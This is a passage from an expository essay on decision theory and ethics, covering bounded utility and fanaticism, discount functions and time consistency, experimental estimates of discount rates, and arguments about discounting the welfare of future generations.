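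Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability zero must allow some margin of error. Wilkinson objects that the rule with this margin would need a further margin too. By the same reasoning, if people may ignore anything with a probability below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

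A simple cut-off also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. "Ten happy years" might have a probability of one half, but it could happen in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which they call tail discounting, that doesn't depend on how finely we describe outcomes. We rank a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties.

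But wherever the cut-off lies, tiny differences in probability around it become decisive. A probability just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a probability just above it of creating one. Tail discounting also doesn't rule out long shots. If the cut-off is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good can still be better.

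Ruth would also have to give up the independence axiom. She presumably prefers a 50% chance of a trillion years to a 50.001% chance of one year. But if we divide both chances by a number that puts the cut-off between them, she must prefer the chance of one year. This is an extreme form of the common ratio effect, and no utility function fits it.

### Small changes in large probabilities

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices are seldom between a tiny chance and a certainty. Voters, for example, can usually make only a tiny difference to a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Someone who distrusts long shots may want a sure benefit to outweigh any sufficiently small change in probability, however much is at stake.

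No consistent person can always choose this way. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 raffle tickets, each worth 1,001 happy years, and exactly one of them will win. A trader offers to add a year to every ticket if she lets him take 1,001 years off one of them. She accepts, because she gains a year in return for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large loss. He then makes the same offer for each of the other tickets, and she accepts each time. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so she is certain to get 1,000 years instead of the 1,001 she started with.

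People who maximise a bounded utility function avoid this by refusing some of the trades, so they sometimes let a small change in probability outweigh a sure gain. Tarsney's example is someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a wonderful future. If this person's utility is close to its limit in that future, saving one more life there adds almost nothing, so they may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. A benefit for everyone alive could matter less than a benefit for a few people that comes only if the past really was horrible. An upper limit therefore does not reliably stop improbable events from dominating a person's choices, although the prospect of doing so was much of its appeal.

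Tarsney suggests that people who dislike recklessness should allow gaps in their preferences. Ruth could leave the trader's offers unranked, accept as many as she likes, and let her earlier choices rule out the last offer. She avoided losing money over the piano and the boat in much the same way. She would then be consistent but have no utility function.

### Whether a finite brain sets a limit

These arguments concern what an upper limit would commit Ruth to, but she might hope that facts about human beings would settle whether her utility has one. One such fact is that neurons can fire only so fast, so any signal by which the brain registers reward has a maximum strength. If the utility of an outcome is the strength of this signal, utility must have an upper limit.

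But the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describe preferences between gambles, and these needn't match the strength of any feeling. Ruth can adopt the rule "choose the gamble with more expected years" without being able to feel a trillion times as pleased about a trillion years. Even if utility did come from pleasure, a limit on how much pleasure she can feel at each moment wouldn't limit the total over a longer and longer life.

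The brain's limits make it hard to know which rule someone follows. Ruth can consider only finitely many gambles in her lifetime, and if any utility function fits her answers, both bounded and unbounded functions will. If she sincerely endorses a rule about every possible number of years, that is some evidence that she follows it, but she may abandon it when the devil offers his later deals.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably tedious. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has lived for more than 300 years and no longer cares about anything. Beckstead and Thomas cite him for the classic case that extra years have limited value. If he was right, the devil can't keep his larger promises, because nobody could stay happy for that long. This would limit how much a single life can be worth to the person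 living it, but not the value of having more people, since each new person starts life without that boredom.

### Limits on the value of the future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it is to achieve a nearly ideal future, sorts views about the world's value by whether they set an upper limit on it and what the limit applies to. It gives human extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1. On this scale, a future worth more than 0.5 is better than a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

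On a linear view, value has no upper limit, and twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A linear view also favours a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 99.999% chance of extinction over a guaranteed utopia in our solar system.

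A limit on the total value of the universe makes little practical difference, because the universe is probably so large, and contains so much life elsewhere, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so for human purposes this view is nearly equivalent to the linear one.

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If it is low enough, a modest utopia might already come close to it. But Forethought points out that such views can violate stochastic dominance, and that much depends on how they combine good and bad things. One method applies the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then adds the results. Another subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the limit to what remains. With the formula x/(x + 1), and its mirror image for bads, the two methods disagree about these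 worlds:

| World | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

On the separate method, a tiny proportion of bads can greatly reduce the value of a vast civilisation. Suppose a utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and a society as bad as the utopia is good gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation across 10²² stars, with that bad society around one star and utopias around all the others, would then achieve less than half of the possible value.

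The joint method is much less demanding, but it has an odd consequence that Forethought calls scale tipping. If a future contained a million galaxies full of misery and just enough happy galaxies to make the total equal to extinction, adding a utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. If bads have no lower limit, the joint method may also favour extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a nearly ideal one.

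Forethought concludes that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. This doesn't establish what people actually prefer. Someone who would always choose the solar-system utopia over the 0.001% gamble doesn't have linear preferences, however odd the alternatives to linearity are. The same person may also reject scale tipping and deny that one bad star spoils 10²² good ones, and then none of these simple formulas describes their preferences.

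### Being unsure about the limit

Ruth may not know whether her values have a limit. If she averages the possibilities, say with a weight of 99% on x/(x + 100) and 1% on a function that gives every year the same value, the average has no upper limit, because the second part keeps growing however small its weight. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion about moral theories. If a person handles uncertainty between theories by expected utility, and never goes against a preference that all the theories share, the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless.

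How much this matters in practice depends on how she scales the functions. Forethought considers someone who is equally confident in one unbounded view and two bounded ones. With extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1, a solar-system utopia might score 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, an average of about 0.53. But this scaling has the strange result that a discovery in astronomy can change how much the unbounded view counts in ordinary choices. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, which made the best achievable future vastly better on the unbounded view. Keeping that future's value at 1 would have meant cutting the view's weight in every ordinary choice by a factor of more than a billion. Other ways of scaling give the unbounded view more influence and can reverse the choice between a safe future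 and a risky one.

Ruth could avoid averaging by acting on whichever view she thinks most likely. But if she were almost evenly divided, a slight change in her confidence could turn her from timid to reckless.

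## The mathematics and psychology of discounting

Ruth's utility could also have an upper limit because distant years count for less. Suppose all her years are equally good, but she divides the value of each one by 1.05 for every year she must wait for it. The total then never exceeds 21 times the value of the first year, even if she lives for ever. This works only if no single year can be arbitrarily good.

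A discount function gives the weight D(t) that a person places now on well-being t years away, with D(0) = 1. In the model that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, the value of the future is

D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

where u₀ is how well things go this year, u₁ how well they go next year, and so on. The model assumes that the values of different years simply add up, which Ruth's friends and years did not.

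### Impatience without time preference

Most reasons for wanting money sooner have nothing to do with time itself. If Ruth takes £100 now, she may have £105 in the bank by next year. If she expects to be richer by then, £100 will matter less to her. Whoever promised her the money might go bankrupt, or she might die before it arrives.

Pure time preference is the impatience that remains after setting aside interest, wealth and risk. Ruth has it if she would rather enjoy a weekend with friends this year than an equally good one in ten years, even when she is certain of both. Only pure time preference belongs in D, because interest changes what she can buy, wealth changes how much a purchase adds to her well-being, and risk changes the probabilities. If she lowered D because she might die and also included her death among the possible outcomes, she would count the same risk twice.

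### Formulas for discounting

*Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) sets out the formulas that researchers use most. In them, r is the annual discount rate and β is an extra penalty on anything delayed. The figures use r = 0.05 and β = 0.9.

| Form | Weight on year t | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/(1 + r)ᵗ | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + rt) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
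| Present-biased | β/(1 + r)ᵗ, but 1 for the present | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Exponential weights fall by the same percentage every year. Hyperbolic weights fall by 4.8% in the first year but only 1.6% between years 40 and 41. They fall so slowly that an endless life of equally good years would have unlimited value, so hyperbolic discounting wouldn't give Ruth's utility an upper limit. Present-biased weights drop once between now and later, then fall exponentially.

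A steeper hyperbola shows why the choice of formula matters. Suppose Ruth values £A in t days at A/(1 + 0.25t). She prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110/1.25 = £88 to her. But she prefers £110 in 31 days, worth 110/8.75 = £12.57, to £100 in 30 days, worth 100/8.5 = £11.76. She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but if she recalculates on day 30, counting t from that day, she compares £100 with £88 and takes the £100.

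A trader could profit from this. Ruth starts with a voucher for £100 on day 30 and pays a few pence to exchange it for £110 on day 31. On day 30 she pays £5 to change it back, since that leaves her with £95 now and she values £110 tomorrow at only £88. If she had foreseen this, she could have refused the first exchange or found a way to bind herself. Her preferences on each day can still satisfy all four axioms. Like the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, she has a utility function each day, but it isn't always the same one.

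Exponential discounting avoids the reversal because adding 30 days to both delays multiplies both values by the same number. It is the only formula that always avoids the reversal. Suppose D(t) is the weight given to a reward after a delay of t, with D(0) = 1. If the weight of a later reward relative to an earlier one depends only on the gap between them, then D(t + s)/D(t) must equal D(s)/D(0), which is D(s). So D(2) = D(1)², D(3) = D(1)³, and so on, which is exponential discounting.

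### When a plan survives

People often conclude that every other form of discounting is irrational. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what is missing from this argument by separating three properties:

- Stationarity: on any given day, moving two rewards by the same number of days doesn't change which one Ruth prefers.
- Time invariance: her preference depends on how far away the rewards are when she chooses, and not on the calendar date.
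- Time consistency: she ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way on whatever day she considers them.

Any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose Ruth's preferences are time-invariant and time-consistent, and she prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. By consistency, she will still prefer the £110 on day 30, when it is one day away and the £100 is available at once. By invariance, she must then prefer £110 tomorrow to £100 today. Moving both rewards 30 days earlier did not change her preference, so her preferences are stationary.

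The argument fails without time invariance. Suppose Ruth assigns her hyperbolic weights to calendar dates on 1 January and never changes them. Thirty days later, she still gives that day a weight of 1/8.5 and the next day 1/8.75, so she waits for the £110 as planned, even though her discounting isn't exponential.

| Ruth's discounting | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
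| Exponential, same rate every day | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, restarted each day | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, fixed to the calendar | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, but the rate changes from day to day | yes | no | no |

The last row shows that exponential discounting doesn't guarantee consistency either. Someone who discounts at 5% today and 20% tomorrow may abandon today's plans.

People do care about particular dates, though it would be odd to treat 1 January as special for no reason. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In its example, a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, but they and their future self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. So discounting at a non-constant rate is not a mistake in itself. It is open to objection when someone restarts the discount schedule each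 day and so keeps overturning earlier plans, but even that objection assumes that people ought to agree with their earlier selves.

### Risks of unknown size

Ruth may also have a good reason for weights that fall quickly at first and slowly later. As *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains, if a promised reward has a 60% chance of still being there when she goes to collect it, she should value it at 60% of the same reward now. The chance that the reward survives until a given day therefore works as a discount function. If the risk of losing it, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ, the chance that it lasts t days is the exponential e^(−λt).

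But Ruth may not know λ. Peter Sozou suggested in 1998 that people might spread their belief over the possible hazard rates, with higher rates less likely according to an exponential curve. If the average rate is k, the chance that the reward survives t days is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is the hyperbolic formula. With k = 0.25, it gives exactly the values in Ruth's choice between £100 and £110, even if she has no pure time preference at all.

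She also keeps to her plan. If the promise is still good on day 30, she has learned that the hazard is probably low, and her estimate of it falls from 1/4 per day to 1/34. The promise now has a 34/35 chance of lasting another day, so £110 tomorrow is worth £106.86 and she waits. If a stranger made her a new offer that day, she would have no such evidence and would take £100 at once. Someone who didn't know that the two promises came from different people might think she had reversed her preferences.

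The rate also falls with simpler beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that a promise has a 1% or a 10% chance of failing each month. For the first month, the average risk is 5.5%. But a promise that has lasted five years almost certainly has the lower risk, so its chance of failing in the next month is only about 1.03%. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued that when the discount rate is uncertain, the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate.

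Which risks a person should discount for depends on what she values. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, consider people with no pure time preference, who don't care less about something just because it comes later. These people face a constant chance m of dying each year and a constant chance M of human extinction. If they care only about their own consumption, they should multiply the value of year t by (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ. If they care equally about all their descendants, and births exactly replace deaths, they should discount only for the risk of extinction. Such a person could therefore discount her own old age more heavily than her family's distant future.

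### Rates from experiments

Researchers usually offer people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and find the point at which they switch. Matousek and colleagues collected 927 estimates of the annual discount rate from 56 studies, with a mean of 0.80 and a median of 0.37. They suspect that researchers often discard estimates near or below zero because these look wrong, but keep implausibly high ones. Correcting for this reduces the mean to 0.33, and some other corrections reduce it to as little as 0.15. The corrections are uncertain, partly because many experiments offer only larger sums for waiting and so can't detect a negative rate.

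At an annual discount rate of 0.33, a benefit a year away counts for 75% as much as one today, and a benefit forty years away counts for about one ninety-thousandth as much. If this were Ruth's rate of pure time preference, she would give up a year with her friends forty years from now for about six extra minutes with them today. Even at a rate of 0.15, she would make the trade for 33 extra hours. Hardly anyone who thought about that trade would accept it.

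The discrepancy probably arises partly because most of these studies treat every dollar as equally valuable. Suppose Ruth finds £133 in a year exactly as good as £100 now. If her well-being rises in proportion to money, her discount rate is 33%. If it rises with the square root of money, £133 gives her 11.53 units and £100 gives her 10, so her rate is only 15%.

The discount rate also varies with the reward. People are less patient about health than about money, and less patient still in some unusual experiments, including one that offered kisses from film stars. A single rate of pure time preference would apply to all these rewards. Matousek and colleagues think limited access to cash and credit matters, since people can borrow against future money but can't move health from one year to another. They also found less patience among students than in broader samples. Macroeconomists typically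 use a rate of about 0.05, which Growiec and Prettner point out is far below the experimental average.

### How strong present bias is

The present-bias parameter β should be easier to interpret, because interest and ordinary risk don't normally single out the present moment. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or work between two dates. Their best estimate of β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 (no present bias) for money, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for tedious work. They also found signs that researchers had reported present bias too readily. Most methods of correcting for this still gave a β of 0.90 to 0.93 for work, but one showed no clear bias for work either.

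In a later review of 86 studies, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) found a stronger effect. They estimate β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, which means a non-monetary reward loses a quarter of its value as soon as it stops being immediate. The difference between money and other rewards makes sense because someone who receives money today can spend it next month, while a snack or a dull task usually affects them when it happens. Present bias was also weaker for work than for things people consume.

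These averages don't show whether the same people abandon their plans. Halevy tested that by asking first-year students in Vancouver how much extra they would need to wait a week for $100. They answered for a payment that day and for one four weeks later, and when the four weeks were up they answered again. Of 117 students, 48% were time-consistent, or 60% ignoring differences of $1. About a quarter of the consistent students had preferences that weren't stationary. Some of these students may have distrusted the experimenter at first, which would fit Sozou's explanation. In the textbook pattern, people are always more impatient about today than about later dates, whichever day today is. Only three students fitted it, and five of 59 in a second version of the experiment.

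Far more students, 21%, had stationary preferences but changed their answers when the date came. Some may have run short of cash. Of 25 students who took the immediate $100 in every choice on at least one of the two dates, only four did so on both. The sums and the sample were small, but the results show that a researcher who asks only once could easily misjudge who will keep to a plan.

### Discounting without delay

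People might also appear to discount hyperbolically because they find discounting difficult. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this with mirrors like those Oprea had used for lotteries. Participants valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, instead of $50 in twelve months. Payment was immediate, so the right answer was $30.64 regardless of how participants felt about waiting.

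Participants undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. This hyperbolic pattern was 86% as strong as when the same questions involved real time. Fitting the present-bias formula to these valuations gave a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything. People who undervalued the shrunken sums also tended to undervalue delayed payments, with a correlation of 0.34.

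The pattern was also much stronger among people who doubted their answers or changed them when asked the same question again. It grew when the team wrote $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" or disguised the dates in the same way. Unsure participants discounted a period more heavily when they valued its two halves separately than when they valued it as a whole. No discount function fits those answers, because the weight for the whole period must equal the product of the weights for its halves.

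Confused participants could exaggerate such results, as critics argued about the lottery mirrors, and most of the questions about real delays involved imaginary money. But the pattern was similar when people chose between real food vouchers. Error also doesn't explain everything. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, people became slightly more patient, by three or four percentage points a year. The equivalent change in the mirrors had the opposite effect. So people seem to have some real present bias about money, though much less than the shape of the curve suggests.

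Outside the laboratory, small mistakes could make a household fail an exact test of exponential discounting. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2024) therefore measures how far 494 American households departed from the model in two years of supermarket purchases. No household fitted it exactly. On average, their purchases would have fitted only if the alternatives they passed up had cost about 25% more. Most of the misfit came from the timing of purchases, since the choice of goods within each period would have fitted if the alternatives had cost about 5% more.

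The estimated discount factor averaged 0.877 for each four-week period, which would make a meal a year away worth only 18% of one today. It seems implausible that people discount meals so steeply. Households can stock up on coffee and sugar when prices are low, so purchase dates may be a poor guide to when people consume them. The test also assumes that tastes stay the same from month to month, so a family that wants more ice cream in summer might fail it even if it always follows its plans.

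### A discount rate for terminal values

None of these figures is a good estimate of how much less Ruth values a later friendship for its own sake. The experimental average of 33% mixes pure time preference with distrust, shortage of cash, the declining value of money and bad arithmetic. Without those other factors, the rate might be zero or slightly positive.

If Ruth multiplies the value of year t by 0.97ᵗ, she may think there is a 3% annual risk of losing what she values, or she may face no risk and just care less about later years. Both explanations predict the same choices until her beliefs about the risk change, so more choices of the same kind won't show which is right. If she learned that the danger had gone and stopped discounting, that would show her impatience had come from her probabilities, as the wish to give penicillin did.

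It would be better to ask her about two equally good weekends with friends, one in twenty years and one in twenty-one, and to tell her that both are certain. This avoids present bias and leaves out money. She may find the certainty hard to imagine, though, and her answer could still depend on how we ask.

Because of present bias, Ruth may prefer to wait for the larger reward when both are far off, then take the smaller one when it arrives. Her choices don't show which preference reflects what she values. A utility function that includes β fits her behaviour at each moment but must change as time passes. Leaving β out gives her one lasting ranking but treats some of her choices as lapses.

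Even a discount rate too small for these experiments to detect would have a large effect over long periods. At 1% a year, a friendship forty years away counts for about two thirds as much as one today, which many people might find acceptable, but a life a thousand years from now counts for only about 1/21,000 as much as a life today.

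## Whether later welfare should count for less

Suppose Ruth is certain of both weekends with her friends, one in twenty years and one in twenty-one, and she still slightly prefers the earlier one. Philosophers have argued less about whether a preference like hers is a mistake than about discounting other people's welfare. A government that discounts later welfare, for example, has to decide how much someone born in 2200 matters compared with someone alive today.

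### The case against discounting

Ramsey wrote in 1928 that pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight just because it is later, was "ethically indefensible" and arose only from a weak imagination. Lloyd (2021) disagrees in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, but quotes Ramsey along with the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting pure time preference for society. Simon Caney gives the usual reason. The date at which people live doesn't make them more or less deserving, or their needs more or less pressing, so it shouldn't affect what others owe them. Gregory Kavka asked why a person's location in time should affect how much help they are owed when their location in space doesn't.

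Even a modest discount rate makes welfare in the distant future count for very little. Yudkowsky calculated that if welfare loses 5% of its weight each year, sparing one person from torture today matters more than sparing 168 people a century from now. At the same rate, someone in 1600 should have been willing to have more than 1.2 billion people burned alive in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake. A defender could reply that we needn't share the priorities of 1600, because each generation should discount from its own position, but would still have to say that people in 1600 would have been right to make the trade.

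The rate of pure time preference matters a great deal for climate policy, where the costs come first and many of the benefits much later. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, describes a well-known dispute between the economists William Nordhaus, who used a rate of 1.5% a year, and Nicholas Stern, who used 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. After 500 years, welfare keeps about 61% of its weight at Stern's rate and about 0.06% at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus attributed Stern's view to British utilitarianism, but John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

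Stern's 0.1% is really a probability. The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit objected in 1992 to discounting for time when the real concern is that later benefits may not happen. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, thinks a discount rate can still be a convenient way to include this risk. Suppose a government is comparing sea wall designs with a model that leaves out asteroids. If an asteroid would make every design equally useless, the government can multiply each later benefit by the chance that no asteroid has struck by then. This may be a good way to account for the risk, but it gives no reason to think that a drowning matters less because it happens later.

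### The two missiles

Lloyd argues that time itself matters, at least to our duties. In Lloyd's example, a woman trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should stop the first.

A survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003 had more mixed results. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad, and 80% chose saving 100 people in each of three generations over saving 300 in this one. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in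 25 years. That choice saves 45 more people now and 55 fewer later, which makes sense only at a discount rate above about 0.8% a year, if only the number and timing of the lives matter.

Lloyd points out that someone can think two deaths equally bad and still think we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. That is true, but the answers that favour discounting are also open to doubt. Frederick suspected that offering a trade between present and future lives might lead people to think that future lives should count for less. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century later, even though they were told it would.

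Lloyd's explanation for why time could matter is that people living at different times can influence different events. The woman in the bunker and the people living in the first town five days from now can affect nearly all the same future events. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of those events will be over, and the residents of the second town will be unable to affect them. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same stretch of the future is a relationship, a little like sharing a nationality, that strengthens the duty to help.

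This seems a weak reason to let a thousand more people die. The argument also has an odd consequence, which Lloyd partly acknowledges. Only people who can have duties share responsibility, so it gives no extra weight to nearby beings who can't, such as animals. If babies can't have duties either, the woman would have a special reason to save the adults in the first town but not their babies.

Lloyd also accepts that the weight on later lives must level off above zero. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths about 1,400 years from now, and any other constant rate eventually leads to the same result, which Lloyd finds unbelievable. If the weight levels off, the discount rate falls over time, so people may plan to prevent the later of two disasters and afterwards feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one.

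### Children and distant descendants

Family ties are a more familiar reason for caring about some people more than others. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about strangers, but does not think that strangers have a lower moral status. Similarly, people might care most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and less again about each later generation. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive rate that had "some traction".

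One of Parfit's two objections to using family ties to justify an ordinary discount rate was that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but a parent has a much stronger reason not to divert it if that person is their child.

Parfit's other objection was that the discount rate would have to fall towards zero. Our extra concern for family fades over the generations, but the concern we owe to everyone does not, so a descendant in the year 5000 may matter to us no more than a stranger but shouldn't matter less. Mogensen accepts that the rate would fall but denies that this is a problem. A falling rate can lead later decision-makers to overturn earlier plans, but they will be different people with different children, so nobody need be contradicting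 themselves.

The comparison with strangers limits how steep the discount can be. If we discounted the welfare of people 500 years from now at Nordhaus's constant rate of 1.5%, we would have to value one member of our own generation above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this takes clan loyalty too far, and suggests that the weight on later welfare should never fall below 1/500. At Nordhaus's rate, it would fall below that after about 417 years.

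Family ties also seem irrelevant to some of the most important choices. A rich country may have to choose between cutting emissions, which would help people in poor countries a century from now, and paying for clinics there today. Many of its citizens are equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives them no reason to count the later group's welfare for less.

Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole, and that a group can have loyalties that none of its members has. He imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, whose children are drowning alongside a stranger. Together they can save two of the three. They have most reason to save both children, even though neither mother's own ties give her a reason to prefer saving the other's child to saving the stranger. Perhaps everyone alive today, taken together, has a similar reason to favour the next generation.

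There would then be no living strangers to compare our descendants with, but Mogensen argues that the limit on discounting would still apply. We could have discovered humans living on other planets, and it is an accident that we haven't, so their absence shouldn't allow us to discount our descendants more steeply.

This is probably the best moral argument for giving less weight to later generations, but it isn't really an argument for pure time preference. If a daughter spent two centuries in suspended animation, kinship would give her parents no reason to care less about what happened to her when she woke up. Time matters here only because it usually separates people from their relatives. Mogensen also thinks most of the favouritism is optional. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheaper one and donating to children in extreme poverty, but nobody thinks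 they must.

### How much the present generation owes

Economists often defend discounting by arguing that people alive today would otherwise have to sacrifice too much. Suppose a sacrifice of 1,000 units of welfare now would produce one unit every year forever. Without discounting, the benefits equal the sacrifice after 1,000 years and then keep growing. Discounted at 1.5% a year, the endless series is worth only about 67 units, so the sacrifice isn't worth making. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on his assumptions, a society with no pure time preference should save at least two thirds of its income, which he thought an "incredible and unacceptable strain".

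The demands would fall on poor people too. In *Summary*, a digest of another paper by Mogensen, Southan (2022) explains that utilitarianism seems to put improving the far future ahead of helping people in extreme poverty today. Tarsney has objected that if excessive demands justified discounting people far away in time, they would equally justify discounting poor people far away in space. Mintz-Woo replies that the scale is different. Rich people could end extreme poverty at fairly small cost if they worked together, whereas the future may contain so many people that serving them would take everything we have.

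But even if morality can't require such sacrifices, it doesn't follow that later welfare is worth less. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) suggests that it would be better for us to give up a large gain so that every later generation could have a small one, but that we are sometimes permitted not to. Discounting is a clumsy substitute for this permission because it also applies when nobody today has to sacrifice anything. Suppose engineers can seal a waste store in one of two ways, at the same cost. One prevents a single death in 100 years, and the other prevents 100 deaths in 500 years. A discount rate of 1.5% a year implies that they should prevent the single death, because the extra 400 years divide each later death's weight by about 386.

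Some kinds of discounting don't protect people alive today from large sacrifices. If the weight on later welfare never falls below 1/500, a large enough future population can still outweigh everyone alive today. But even if later welfare counts in full, we have a reason to save less if later generations will be richer than we are, because extra money will do less for them.

### Deferring to what people choose

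Perhaps people should decide for themselves how much their own later years count. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out that if the aim is to satisfy people's preferences, their preference for having things sooner counts too. That preference may be irrational, but so is caring about the New York Knicks, a basketball team, and we don't ignore people's preferences about that.

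This is a good defence of Ruth. If she would still prefer the earlier weekend after thinking it over, her utility function should include that preference. But as Marginal Revolution also notes, the argument doesn't extend to later generations. Ruth bears the loss herself when she gives up a larger pleasure next year for a smaller one today, but when her generation does something similar, the loss falls on people who haven't agreed to it, and most of them can't.

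People's private impatience doesn't predict what they want governments to do. Lloyd cites one survey in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about public policy, and another that found no connection. A government that based its discount rate on how people save couldn't claim to be following their views about future generations.

### Discounting in an expanding civilisation

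A sceptic might expect a growing civilisation to outrun a modest discount rate. In *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a post on LessWrong, Goetz argued that it couldn't. He imagined a civilisation spreading through the galaxy at the speed of light from its centre. The galaxy is roughly a flat disc, so the number of stars within reach grows at first with the square of the time. Goetz assumed that welfare is proportional to the number of stars and that its weight halves every ten years. The value of year t, as we see it now, is then proportional to

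t² × 2^(−t/10)

The discount eventually outweighs the growth in the number of stars because that growth slows down. Between years 10 and 20 the number of stars quadruples, which more than makes up for the discount halving the value of each. Between years 100 and 110 it rises by only 21%. After about year 24, each further decade less than doubles the number of stars, so the discounted value falls, and by a larger percentage each decade. If the civilisation could expand in three dimensions, the turning point would come at about year 38.

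But the post mixes up two of its figures. It gives the total value of the future as about 6,006 units and the value of the first ten years as 5,805, which would leave 3.3% for everything later. In fact, 5,805 is the value of everything after the first ten years. The share that falls before year T is

1 − 2^(−T/10) × (1 + k + k²/2), where k = 0.0693T

which gives these results:

| Period | Share of total value |
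|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.3% |
| First 50 years | 67% |
| First 100 years | 96.9% |
| First 200 years | 99.99% |

So the next decade holds very little of the value, and the most valuable year is about the 29th. Goetz is still right about the far future, because everything after the first thousand years adds only about two parts in 10²⁷ of the total value. Someone with this discount rate would hardly care whether life died out after that.

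The timescale depends entirely on the discount rate. Goetz took his from investments, which he said roughly double in value every ten years. At 0.1% a year, the first century would hold less than 0.02% of the value, and it would take about 6,900 years to reach 97%. Investment returns are also poor evidence of what people value for its own sake because, as one commenter pointed out, someone who cares only about a purchase in the distant future will make the same investments as someone who discounts later welfare at the market rate.

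Several readers took the calculation as a reason not to discount exponentially. Goetz replied that every other kind of discounting is inconsistent, but that is true only of discount schedules that restart each day. Someone who fixed the weights to calendar dates could stick to a plan without letting the weight of the far future fall toward zero. Goetz also acknowledged that without discounting, the far future might outweigh every concern about the present.

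### Adding up an endless future

Without discounting, a future that never ends may have infinite total value. A future with one unit of welfare every year and a future with two both add up to infinity, although the second is better in every year. Discounting at 5% a year gives them totals of 21 and 42.

Ord points out that Ruth still faces the problem unless she is certain that the world will end, and sometimes even then. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the expected length of the future is one divided by that risk, which gives 1,000 years at 0.1% and a million years at 0.0001%. Someone who thinks every annual risk between zero and 1% is equally likely has to average these lengths, and the average is infinite because the risk might be arbitrarily close to zero.

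Perhaps we could rank endless futures without adding them up. Two conditions seem reasonable:

- Pareto: if one future is at least as good as another for every generation, and better for at least one, it is better.
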